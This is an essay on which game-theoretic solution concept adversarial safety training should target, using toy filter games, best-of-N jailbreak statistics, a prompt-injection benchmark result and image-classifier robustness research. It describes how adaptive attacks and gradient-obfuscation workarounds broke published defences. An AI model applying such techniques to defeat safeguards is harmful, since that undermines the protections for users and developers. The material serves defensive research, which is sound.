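# Which game-theoretic solution concept should adversarial safety training aim for?

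## The solution concepts, and two small games in which they disagree

Adversarial safety training aims to make machine-learning models safer by training them against an attacker. The attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, such as an image with a few altered pixels or a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon. The defender, which is the model or safeguard under training, learns from those failures. Each side's success depends on what the other does, so researchers describe the process as a game and use game theory to say where it settles. Game theory defines "settled" in several ways. Each definition is a solution concept, a rule that picks out which combinations of strategies count as an outcome of a game, and two solution concepts can pick different outcomes in the same game. What anyone can expect of the released model depends on which kind of outcome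 training was heading for and how close it came before it stopped.

In red-teaming, people or a language model write prompts meant to draw harmful responses, and a judge (a reward model, a classifier or a person) decides whether each response is safe. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests attacked, that draw a harmful response. Adversarial fine-tuning uses the results to change the model's weights. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), for example, an attacker model receives a harmful objective and exchanges messages with a defender model for a limited number of turns. A scorer measures how far each response meets the objective, and reinforcement learning updates the attacker, the defender or both. In debate, two models argue for competing answers to a question in front of a judge, in the hope that a false answer is harder to defend when an opponent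 has a strong incentive to expose it.

### Strategies and payoffs

A strategy is a complete plan of play. For a chatbot, that means a mapping from every possible prompt to a response. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on training an attacker and a defender model against each other, represents the defender's strategy as a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. With a pure strategy, a player takes a definite action, while with a mixed strategy, the player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. A best response is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player.

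In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Safety training often isn't zero-sum, although it often looks that way. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the defender's reward on harmful objectives is one minus the attacker's score. Those two rewards always add up to one, so that part of the game is effectively zero-sum. But the defender also gets a reward on benign requests, without which it could win by refusing everything, and the attacker gets one for sticking to the style of attack it was given. With these added rewards, both players can gain or lose at once. The two games below show why this matters.

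### Game one: two filters, two attacks

Suppose a developer has two safety filters and an attacker has two kinds of attack. The entries are the defender's chance of failing.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Filter 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The attacker wants this number high and the defender wants it low, so the game is zero-sum. On its own, filter 1 has a worst case of 0.7 and filter 2 has a worst case of 0.5. A developer who has to pick one filter and wants to minimize the worst case picks filter 2.

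Mixing does better. Let the defender use filter 1 with probability $p$ and filter 2 otherwise, drawing afresh for each query. Attack 1 then succeeds with probability $0.1p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.4p$, and attack 2 with probability $0.7p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.6p$. Raising $p$ helps against attack 1 and hurts against attack 2, so the worst case is lowest where the two lines cross, at $p = 0.4$. Both attacks then succeed with probability 0.34. That mix is the defender's minimax strategy, the one whose worst-case loss is smallest. With $L(x,y)$ for the defender's expected loss when the defender plays $x$ and the attacker plays $y$, the definition is

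$$x^* \in \arg\min_x \max_y L(x,y).$$

Similarly, if the attacker plays attack 1 with probability 0.6, each filter fails with probability 0.34, so the attacker can guarantee that failure rate whatever the defender does.

It is no accident that the two numbers agree. If both sides had to use pure strategies, the order of moves would matter a great deal. A defender who picks a filter in plain view suffers 0.5 at best, whereas an attacker who shows its attack in advance gets only 0.1, because each attack has a filter that stops it nine times in ten. Moving second is an advantage. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing removes it. His minimax theorem holds for any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, and in terms of losses it reads

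$$\min_x \max_y L(x,y) = \max_y \min_x L(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ range over mixed strategies. The common number is the value of the game, here 0.34.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. With $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff and $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } s_i.$$

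In finite two-player zero-sum games, the defender's Nash equilibrium strategies are its minimax strategies, even though this definition does not refer to a worst case. If both sides play their minimax mixes, the defender's mix keeps the failure rate at 0.34 or below and the attacker's keeps it at 0.34 or above. The rate is then exactly 0.34 and neither side can improve alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, suppose a Nash equilibrium has failure rate $c$. The attacker cannot get more than $c$ against the defender's strategy, so $c$ is that strategy's worst case. No defence has a better worst case, because every defence fails at a rate of at least $c$ against the attacker's equilibrium strategy. The defender's equilibrium strategy is therefore a minimax strategy.

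Exploitability measures how far a defence is from this standard. It is what a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy beyond the value of the game, or $\max_y L(x,y) - v$. In game one, filter 2 alone has exploitability $0.5 - 0.34 = 0.16$, filter 1 has 0.36, and the 40/60 mix has zero. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative, the duality gap, for games in which two language models compete for a judge's preference. The duality gap adds up what a best-responding opponent could gain against each player's strategy, and it is zero only at equilibrium. Both measures need the true best response, which nobody can compute for large models, so even a very good attack search, like those run on Go programs, yields only a lower bound.

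### What training has to do to get there

A training process may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. This happens in game one if the two players take turns best-responding. The attacker responds to filter 1 with attack 2, the defender switches to filter 2, the attacker goes back to attack 1, the defender returns to filter 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A developer who stops at any point in the cycle ships a single filter with a worst case of 0.5 or 0.7.

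More careful update rules avoid this particular loop, but *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no rule of play meeting a minimal set of requirements converges to Nash equilibria in every game. The paper concludes that Nash equilibrium does not fully describe what players do in the long run. The result does not rule out convergence in a favourable class such as zero-sum games. Cai and colleagues separate algorithms whose average over all rounds of training approaches equilibrium from algorithms whose final model does. This difference matters even in zero-sum games, because developers release the final model, while an average-iterate guarantee applies to a mixture of every checkpoint, which hardly anybody deploys.

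Neural networks do not obviously meet the conditions of the minimax theorem. Von Neumann's proof requires that the set of strategies contain every mixture of its members, and that the loss of a mixture equal the same mixture of the losses. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't satisfy this, because the resulting network has no predictable relation to either. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, point out that researchers typically train a single pair of networks in this setting, where the classical existence result has no counterpart. They therefore consider the functions or distributions that the networks represent instead of the weights. Many games of interest then have the structure the proof requires, and Gidel and colleagues prove an approximate minimax theorem for a large class of them, including the video game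 StarCraft II. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that any given training run finds the approximate solution.

### Ten tries instead of one

The figure of 0.34 is a chance per attempt. Chatbots usually let people try again, and if an attacker gets ten attempts against fresh, independent draws of the filter, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.34)^{10} \approx 0.98.$$

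With filter 2 alone, and attack 1 repeated ten times, the attacker's chance of getting through at least once would be about 0.999. The mix was much better than the best single filter in the one-shot game (0.34 against 0.5), but it is barely better after ten tries. Drawing a filter once per attacker, with the same 40/60 odds, and keeping it does not help either. The attacker can use attack 1 six times and attack 2 four times and get through about 99% of the time.

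So the number of attempts belongs in the definition of the game. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) has a notation for this, ASR@N, the attack success rate under N attempts. A harmful query counts as broken if the judge marks at least one of the N responses as a jailbreak. The paper also gives each query $i$ its own success probability $\theta_i$ for a single attempt, and that detail matters a lot. If attempts are independent, the average over $K$ queries is

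$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-\theta_i)^N\right],$$

which is lower than the figure one gets by plugging in the average $\theta$. Take a set of queries where half succeed 68% of the time and half never do. The average is again 0.34, but ten tries break only half of the queries, because no amount of retrying opens the other half.

Real figures fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how an older Anthropic model did on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. A single strong attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those last two figures would have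 been about 38% and 99%. The ten-attempt result is close to that prediction, but the hundred-attempt result is far below it, as one would expect if some scenarios were much harder than others. A developer who quotes only the 4.7% understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

### When the payoffs stop being opposites

Minimax and Nash disagree once the attacker and the defender care about different things, which takes only a small change to game one. Suppose a success with attack 2 is worth twice as much to the attacker as one with attack 1, perhaps because it extracts a full recipe instead of a fragment, while the defender considers both equally bad.

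The defender's minimax strategy does not change, because it depends only on the defender's own losses: 0.4 on filter 1, worst case 0.34. The Nash equilibrium does change. In equilibrium the defender's mix has to leave the attacker indifferent between its two attacks. Otherwise the attacker would use only one of them, and the defender would switch to the filter that stops it. Indifference now means

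$$0.5 - 0.4p = 2(0.1 + 0.6p),$$

so $p = 0.1875$. The attacker's equilibrium mix stays where it was, at 60% attack 1, and the defender's failure rate in equilibrium stays at 0.34. An evaluator who watched the two play would see no difference. But the defender's mix now contains much less of filter 1, and somebody who simply used attack 1 every time would succeed with probability 0.425. Against the opponent that the equilibrium assumes, who uses attack 1 60% of the time, the Nash strategy does exactly as well as the minimax strategy. It does better against an attacker who uses attack 1 less often than that and worse against one who uses it more often, which is why its worst case is higher.

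*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from physical security in which "worst case" can mean two different things. A defender has one guard for three targets. The attacker finds all three equally attractive, but the defender values catching the attacker more at some than at others. To minimise the attacker's best payoff, the defender should guard each target with probability 1/3. To maximise its own worst payoff, it should guard them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The uneven weights correspond to the minimax strategy of game one, since they limit the defender's own losses. (Papers that count payoffs instead of losses call this maximin, and use "minimax" for minimising the opponent's best payoff.) In red-teaming, training a model to minimise the attacker's score is like guarding the targets evenly, and it is the right policy only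 if that score measures what the developer wants to prevent.

Equilibria in zero-sum games are also interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of one player can be paired with any equilibrium strategy of the other and the payoffs stay the same. A defender can therefore pick one without knowing which one the attacker has in mind. General games don't guarantee this, although Korzhyk and colleagues prove that it holds in the class of security games they study.

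### Game two: the value of committing first

Von Neumann's theorem implies that the order of moves doesn't matter in game one. In other games a player can gain by moving first, and a standard example has just four cells. The row player's payoff comes first in each pair, and both players want high numbers.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Conitzer (2016) works through this game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. If both players choose at the same time, Top gives the row player one unit more than Bottom whatever the column player does. The row player therefore plays Top, the column player expects this and plays Left, and each gets 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

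Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is a looser concept. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair of moves from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player their own part, much as a traffic light tells one driver to go and another to stop. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. For the row player, with $P(r,c)$ the probability of the pair $(r,c)$, the condition is

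$$\sum_{c} P(r,c)\left[u_1(r,c) - u_1(r',c)\right] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every recommended } r \text{ and alternative } r',$$

and the column player has a matching condition. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these inequalities, with the two draws independent. Many games have correlated equilibria that pay both players more than any Nash equilibrium does. Game two has none. A row player told to play Bottom would always disobey, so the mediator can only ever recommend Top. A column player who knows that will only follow a recommendation of Left. The row player gets 1 again.

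Now let the row player commit. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when a leader commits first and a follower best-responds to the commitment:

$$x^* \in \arg\max_x u_1(x, b(x)), \qquad b(x) \in \arg\max_y u_2(x,y).$$

If the row player commits to Bottom, the column player does better with Right (1 against 0), and the row player gets 2. The commitment doubles the row player's payoff, even though no rational player would choose Bottom in the simultaneous game. The commitment has to be binding, because a row player who merely announced Bottom would be tempted to switch to Top and get 3, and a column player who foresaw this would play Left.

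Committing to a mix does better still. If the row player commits to Top with probability $q$, the column player expects $q$ from Left and $1-q$ from Right, and so goes Right as long as $q$ is below one half. The row player's payoff is then $3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q$. At $q = 0.49$ that is 2.49. At exactly one half the column player is indifferent, and the row player gets 2.5 if the tie breaks in the leader's favour. If it breaks the other way, the row player gets 0.5, so a leader unsure about ties should stop slightly short. (The version with favourable ties is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.)

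Committing to a mix differs from choosing at random which pure strategy to commit to. If the row player tosses a coin in public and then commits to the result, the column player sees whether it is Top or Bottom and responds to that, and the row player averages 1.5. The gain from committing to a mix depends on the column player knowing the odds but not the draw. A developer who chooses at random between two filters on every query is committing to a mix. Picking one filter at random, installing it and leaving it there for attackers to study is equivalent to the public coin toss.

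Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to find the best commitment efficiently in their 2006 paper, *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. For each of the follower's moves, their method finds the leader's best mix among those to which that move is a best response, and then keeps the best result. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In game two, Left is a best response when $q$ is at least one half, and the leader then gets $q$, which is at most 1. Right is a best response when $q$ is at most one half, and the leader then gets $2+q$, which is at most 2.5. No comparably fast method is known for finding Nash equilibria in general two-player games, and Conitzer reports hardness results that lead most computer scientists to expect none.

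*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that in two-player games the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as the same player's payoffs in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Conitzer explains why by starting from the problem of finding the correlated equilibrium that is best for the row player. This problem has one group of constraints to keep the row player obedient and another to keep the column player obedient. A row player who can commit does not need the first group. Removing it cannot lower the row player's maximum payoff, and the remaining problem is exactly the leader's. Von Stengel and Zamir add that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. A released model faces many attackers at once, so a developer who relies on the theorem has to treat them as a single opponent.

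The advantage also disappears in zero-sum games, where, by the minimax theorem, the best commitment is worth exactly the value of the game. Commitment helps in game two because the players' interests partly overlap, in that both prefer Bottom-Right to Bottom-Left. Some overlap of this kind exists in security. Korzhyk and colleagues note that an attacker's payoff can include the cost of mounting the attack, which the defender may not care about. A visible commitment to a strong defence can deter an attacker for whom attacks are expensive, but not one who wants only the defender's failure.

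The altered version of game one, where the attacker places a high value on attack 2, shows what a Stackelberg defender gains and risks. If the defender plays filter 1 with probability slightly above 0.1875, this attacker will choose attack 2, which filter 2 mostly stops.

| Defender's strategy | Weight on filter 1 | Failure rate against the assumed attacker | Worst case over both attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
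| Minimax | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Nash | 0.1875 | 0.34 | 0.425 |
| Stackelberg | just above 0.1875 | about 0.21 | about 0.42 |

If the Stackelberg defender is right about what the attacker wants, it fails about a fifth of the time, compared with a third for the minimax defender. If the attacker is instead indifferent between kinds of success, the same filter mix fails about 42% of the time. The minimax strategy requires no assumptions about the attacker's motives, so it seems safer for a public chatbot, whose attackers range from bored teenagers to organised criminals. Its advantage is less clear for a safeguard that faces one well-understood kind of adversary.

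### Two meanings of regret

The concepts so far describe a resting point. No-regret learning describes a process. A player who repeats a game for $T$ rounds compares the losses it suffered with those of the best single strategy it could have used throughout:

$$R_T = \frac{1}{T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(x_t,y_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(x,y_t)\right].$$

Learning is no-regret if this average approaches or falls below zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. Suppose the attacker in game one alternates between its two attacks, and the defender always installs the filter that would have stopped the previous one. The defender then meets attack 1 with filter 2 and attack 2 with filter 1, losing 0.5 and 0.7 in turn, an average of 0.6. Keeping filter 2 in place would have lost 0.3 on average, so the defender's regret is 0.3 per round and does not shrink. Responding only to the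 previous attack is therefore a poor learning rule against an opponent who switches attacks. A no-regret rule would do about as well as filter 2 here, and when both players follow such rules, their play over time is connected to equilibria. But the guarantee covers only an average over many rounds, so a defender with low regret can still fail badly in the next one.

Minimax regret has a similar name and a different meaning. It concerns the shortfall from the best achievable result in each situation. With $\theta$ for the situation,

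$$\min_x \max_\theta \left[L(x,\theta) - \min_{x'} L(x',\theta)\right].$$

If we add a third attack to game one that beats either filter with probability 0.9, every mix of filters has a worst case of 0.9, so the minimax criterion no longer distinguishes between them. Minimax regret still does. Every mix does equally well against attack 3, so the regret there is zero, and the choice depends only on attacks 1 and 2, where the best weight on filter 1 is again 0.4. Researchers who train agents on generated environments use minimax regret for this reason, since some of those environments are unsolvable. However, a strategy with low regret can still fail 90% of the time.

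Attack 3 also shows a limit of minimax. A worst-case guarantee holds only for a threat set, the set of attacks that the person stating it has in mind. The figure of 0.34 was correct for a threat set of two attacks, but the guarantee doesn't cover a third.

### Who moves when, after release

Published accounts of adversarial training disagree about the order of moves. Cai and colleagues classify attacker-defender training as synchronous interaction, with both sides acting in the same round. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) instead treats the standard formulation of adversarial training for image classifiers as a sequential game, because the attacker chooses a perturbation for a classifier that already exists. The order would not matter in finite games with mixed strategies, but it matters for the losses of neural networks because the minimum of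 the maximum and the maximum of the minimum can differ. According to the paper, a Nash equilibrium may not exist in such games, but a strategy with the smallest worst-case loss does, provided the loss is continuous and the strategy sets are closed and bounded. Finding that strategy is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

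Language models add a complication, since two orders are in play at once. Within a conversation the attacker moves first: it sends a prompt, and the model responds. That is the order in *MAGIC*, whose solution concept is subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which play is also optimal after moves that the equilibrium never reaches. With $r_D$ for the defender's reward, $y_A$ for the prompt and $y_D$ for the response, the defender's half of the definition is

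$$\pi_D^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)} \mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)}\left[r_D(y_A,y_D)\right] \quad \text{for every prompt } y_A.$$

Subgame perfection requires a good response to every prompt, while plain Nash equilibrium requires one only to the prompts that the attacker sends. This gap is narrower in a zero-sum game, because the attacker would switch to any unsent prompt that was sure to do better than its present ones. If the attacker also earns rewards for style or variety, it may have no reason to send some prompt that the model would answer disastrously, so a Nash equilibrium can include that disastrous response. Subgame perfection rules it out, as long as the judge behind $r_D$ scores responses correctly.

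Over the life of a model, the order is reversed. The developer trains the model and releases it with fixed weights, which determine the entire mapping from prompts to responses, including the probability of each response. Attackers then try things, keep what works and share it. The developer is therefore the leader of a Stackelberg game and the attackers are followers, even though the model speaks last in each exchange. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero but failed once attackers adapted to them.

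A Stackelberg follower has to see the leader's commitment, but Korzhyk and colleagues consider attackers who might not. Their setting was airports and airlines, where watching the guards takes time and some guards are undercover. They found that in a broad class of security games, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash strategy, so it remains a best response even if the attacker acts without observing it. The result breaks down when the attacker can hit several targets at once. That exception seems closer to the situation of a chatbot, whose attackers can try many harmful requests in an afternoon. Chatbots are also easier to observe. Anyone can query a public model, and if the weights are downloadable, an attacker can inspect the whole commitment and practice attacks on it in private.

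How long the commitment lasts depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that serves a model from its own machines can retrain it after an attack or put a new filter in front of it. Either change amounts to a new commitment and starts a new round of the game. Nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded, so the developer of an open-weight model can make the leader's move only once.

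## Image classifiers trained against worst-case perturbations

Work on attack-resistant image classifiers usually states its goal as a minimax problem. By 2017 researchers knew that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier mislabel an image, and they had proposed many defences, mostly against particular attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the guarantee they wanted and wrote it as an objective:

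$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an image with correct label $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over such images, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The threat set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the perturbations the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker picks $\delta$ knowing $\theta$, so the defender is a leader who commits to a pure strategy, a single set of weights.

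Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. The inner search, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point in the threat set. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back inside the threat set. The CIFAR-10 runs used seven steps. The outer step then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem justifies this update by showing that, at a true worst-case perturbation, a small step against the ordinary gradient also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks violate the theorem's assumptions, so Mądry and colleagues relied on observing that the loss under attack fell steadily.

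Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Small networks lost more. Like a chatbot that refuses every request, some small networks trained against the strong attacker gave every image the same label, which no perturbation can change.

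### What a low training loss guarantees

If the objective is close to zero, no perturbation in the threat set fools the network, except perhaps on rare images. The objective guarantees nothing about perturbations outside that set. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (on a scale of 0 to 1), and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that size. An attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object is using moves that were not part of the training game.

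The inner search may also miss the worst perturbation, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty, and its worst-case accuracy can't be determined from these scores. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that it was not much lower. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much worse perturbations could exist.

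A weak search for perturbations does more damage in training than in testing. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Latorre and colleagues trained a network against the one-step attack only. By the end of training, it scored 94% against that attack, 75% on clean images and 1.5% against ten-step PGD. It scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones because it had adapted to the narrow set of perturbations that this attack produces.

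### Defences that only hindered the search

A defence can also look robust because it makes the worst perturbation hard to find without removing it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and found that seven looked strong because of what it calls obfuscated gradients. Some put a step without a useful derivative in front of the network, some randomised the input, and others chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

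The remedies were fairly simple. Where a processing step had no derivative, the attackers ran it normally on the forward pass and substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Without any added adversarial training, four of them had 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network still had 47% accuracy, close to the original figure.

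This was good evidence for the minimax objective, though not proof. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They also listed warning signs, such as random guessing that finds errors which gradient attacks miss. Other researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs don't cover every case, so their absence doesn't show that a defence works. Published defences also kept failing. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more in 2020, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*.

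### An attacker with the wrong objective

The developer cares about classification error, which is 0 when the correct label gets the highest score and 1 otherwise. Because the error jumps between these two values, it provides no useful gradient for training. Standard adversarial training therefore has the defender minimize and the attacker maximize a smooth substitute, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Robey and colleagues argue that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it keeps the error low, but raising it doesn't guarantee that the error rises.

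Their example has ten classes. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the classifier is still barely right. Another perturbation gives the correct label 0.49 and a wrong label 0.51, which causes an error. Cross-entropy is about 2.21 for the first perturbation and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker maximising it picks the first, even though it causes no error. This problem doesn't arise with only two classes, because a higher loss always means a smaller lead for the correct label.

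The proposed fix gives each player its own objective. For every wrong label $j$, the attacker searches for the perturbation that most raises $j$'s score above the correct label's, and it keeps the best one found. The defender goes on minimising cross-entropy, written $\ell$, on the result:

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\right], \qquad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\max_{j\ne y}\left[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\right].$$

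The attacker maximises a quantity that is positive exactly when the classifier errs, so maximising it fully would find an error wherever one exists. The players' payoffs are no longer opposites, which makes this a non-zero-sum game with the defender as leader. But the solution concept changes less than the paper's title suggests. Measured in classification errors, the players remain strictly opposed, and the defender still seeks the minimax classifier. Each side needs a different proxy for those errors in order to use gradients. The attacker's search is still approximate, so accuracy under attack remains only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

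In experiments, the new method mostly improved stability. During standard training, robust accuracy tends to peak and then decline, a pattern called robust overfitting. Against ten-step PGD, the standard network's accuracy fell from 46.7% at its best checkpoint to 39.9% at its last, while the new method's fell from 45.7% to 45.4%. A developer who tests saved checkpoints and keeps the best one would get about the same robustness from either method.

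When used to test nine highly ranked CIFAR-10 classifiers, the new attack gave results within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best classifier kept 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported six years earlier for the same threat set. The newer figures are from 2023 and should be treated as historical. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the conceptual argument.

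### When taking turns fails

The endless cycle between two filters in game one has a counterpart here. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of features, $+1$ or $-1$. Each feature leans slightly towards the correct label, and the attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature is non-robust if its lean is at most $\varepsilon$.

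Suppose a feature averages 0.01 on positive examples and $-0.01$ on negative ones, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. A classifier trained on clean data gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker then shifts the average on positive examples to $-0.01$, and retraining on the shifted data makes the weight negative. When the attacker shifts the average to 0.03, retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that weights on non-robust features keep changing sign in this way, and that with enough such features the classifier never converges.

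Yet a robust equilibrium exists, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts zero weight on all non-robust features. The attack that supports it shifts each non-robust feature just far enough to bring its average to zero, so the feature carries no information. The strongest available attack would shift the feature further and reverse its signal, which the classifier could then exploit.

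The defender can get there by anticipating the attacker. In a linear model the worst perturbation has a formula, and substituting it into the training loss gives

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\right)\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and the last term discourages large weights. In the example, a unit of weight on the feature gains 0.01 on average and costs 0.02, so the best weight is zero. This is a leader's calculation, since it scores each classifier by what the attacker would do to *that* classifier. Alternating best responses score it against an attack aimed at its predecessor.

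Balcan and colleagues compared alternation with direct minimisation on synthetic data with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time. Alternation produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimisation produced one with 70% on both. On telling handwritten zeros from ones, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% with alternation and 80% with direct minimisation.

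The theorem does not show that Mądry and colleagues' method is broken, because the proof assumes linear models and a defender who fully refits in each round. Ordinary adversarial training instead updates the weights by one small step and then computes new perturbations. When Balcan and colleagues allowed one gradient step per round, the two procedures did about equally well, but alternation got worse as they added steps. The danger seems greatest for a developer who collects a batch of attacks, trains the model until it resists them, and only then looks for new ones.

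### One classifier or a random draw?

Mądry and colleagues' defender commits to one network. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that this is a mistake. They considered an attacker who pays a small penalty for changing images and therefore moves only those close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. Once those images have left the strip beside the boundary, the few images of the other class in that strip are in the majority there, and the classifier's best response is to relabel it. That invites a different attack, so no pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium. (Without the penalty an equilibrium can exist, but a trivial one in which the attacker moves every image and the classifier can do nothing about it.)

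The missing equilibrium matters less than it might seem, because attackers move second and the classifier is judged by its worst case. Pinot and colleagues also claim, more relevantly, that some mixture of classifiers beats any deterministic one against the penalised attacker. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a mixture kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. I would not put much weight on that gap, because *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that existing methods for building such mixtures are more vulnerable than first claimed.

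Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let both sides randomise. They proved that, under mild conditions on the loss, the game's min-max and max-min values are then equal, much as in von Neumann's theorem, so approximate mixed equilibria exist. They illustrate the benefit of randomising with points on a line. Half the data has label $-1$ and sits at 0, and the other half has label $+1$ and is split evenly between $-1$ and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers $+1$ only to the left of $-1/2$, and another only to the right of $1/2$. Under attack, each classifier alone fails on every point. A fair coin toss between them fails 3/4 of the time, because the attacker has to guess which way to push the points at 0.

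But a classifier that always answers $-1$ fails only half the time, which is less often than the coin toss. The example therefore shows only that mixing improves on those two classifiers, not on deterministic classifiers in general.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that with two classes, every randomised classifier has a deterministic counterpart that does at least as well in the worst case. The counterpart answers $+1$ wherever the randomised classifier's probability of answering $+1$ exceeds some threshold between 0 and 1. To see why one of these thresholds must work, suppose the attacker can raise that probability to at most 0.3 on an image whose correct answer is $-1$. The randomised classifier then fails on it 30% of the time, and the deterministic versions fail on it for exactly the thresholds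 below 0.3, which are 30% of all thresholds. Images whose correct answer is $+1$ work the same way. The average failure rate over all thresholds therefore equals the randomised classifier's, so at least one threshold does no worse. However, this counterpart may lie outside the family of networks that the developer can train, in which case randomising can still help.

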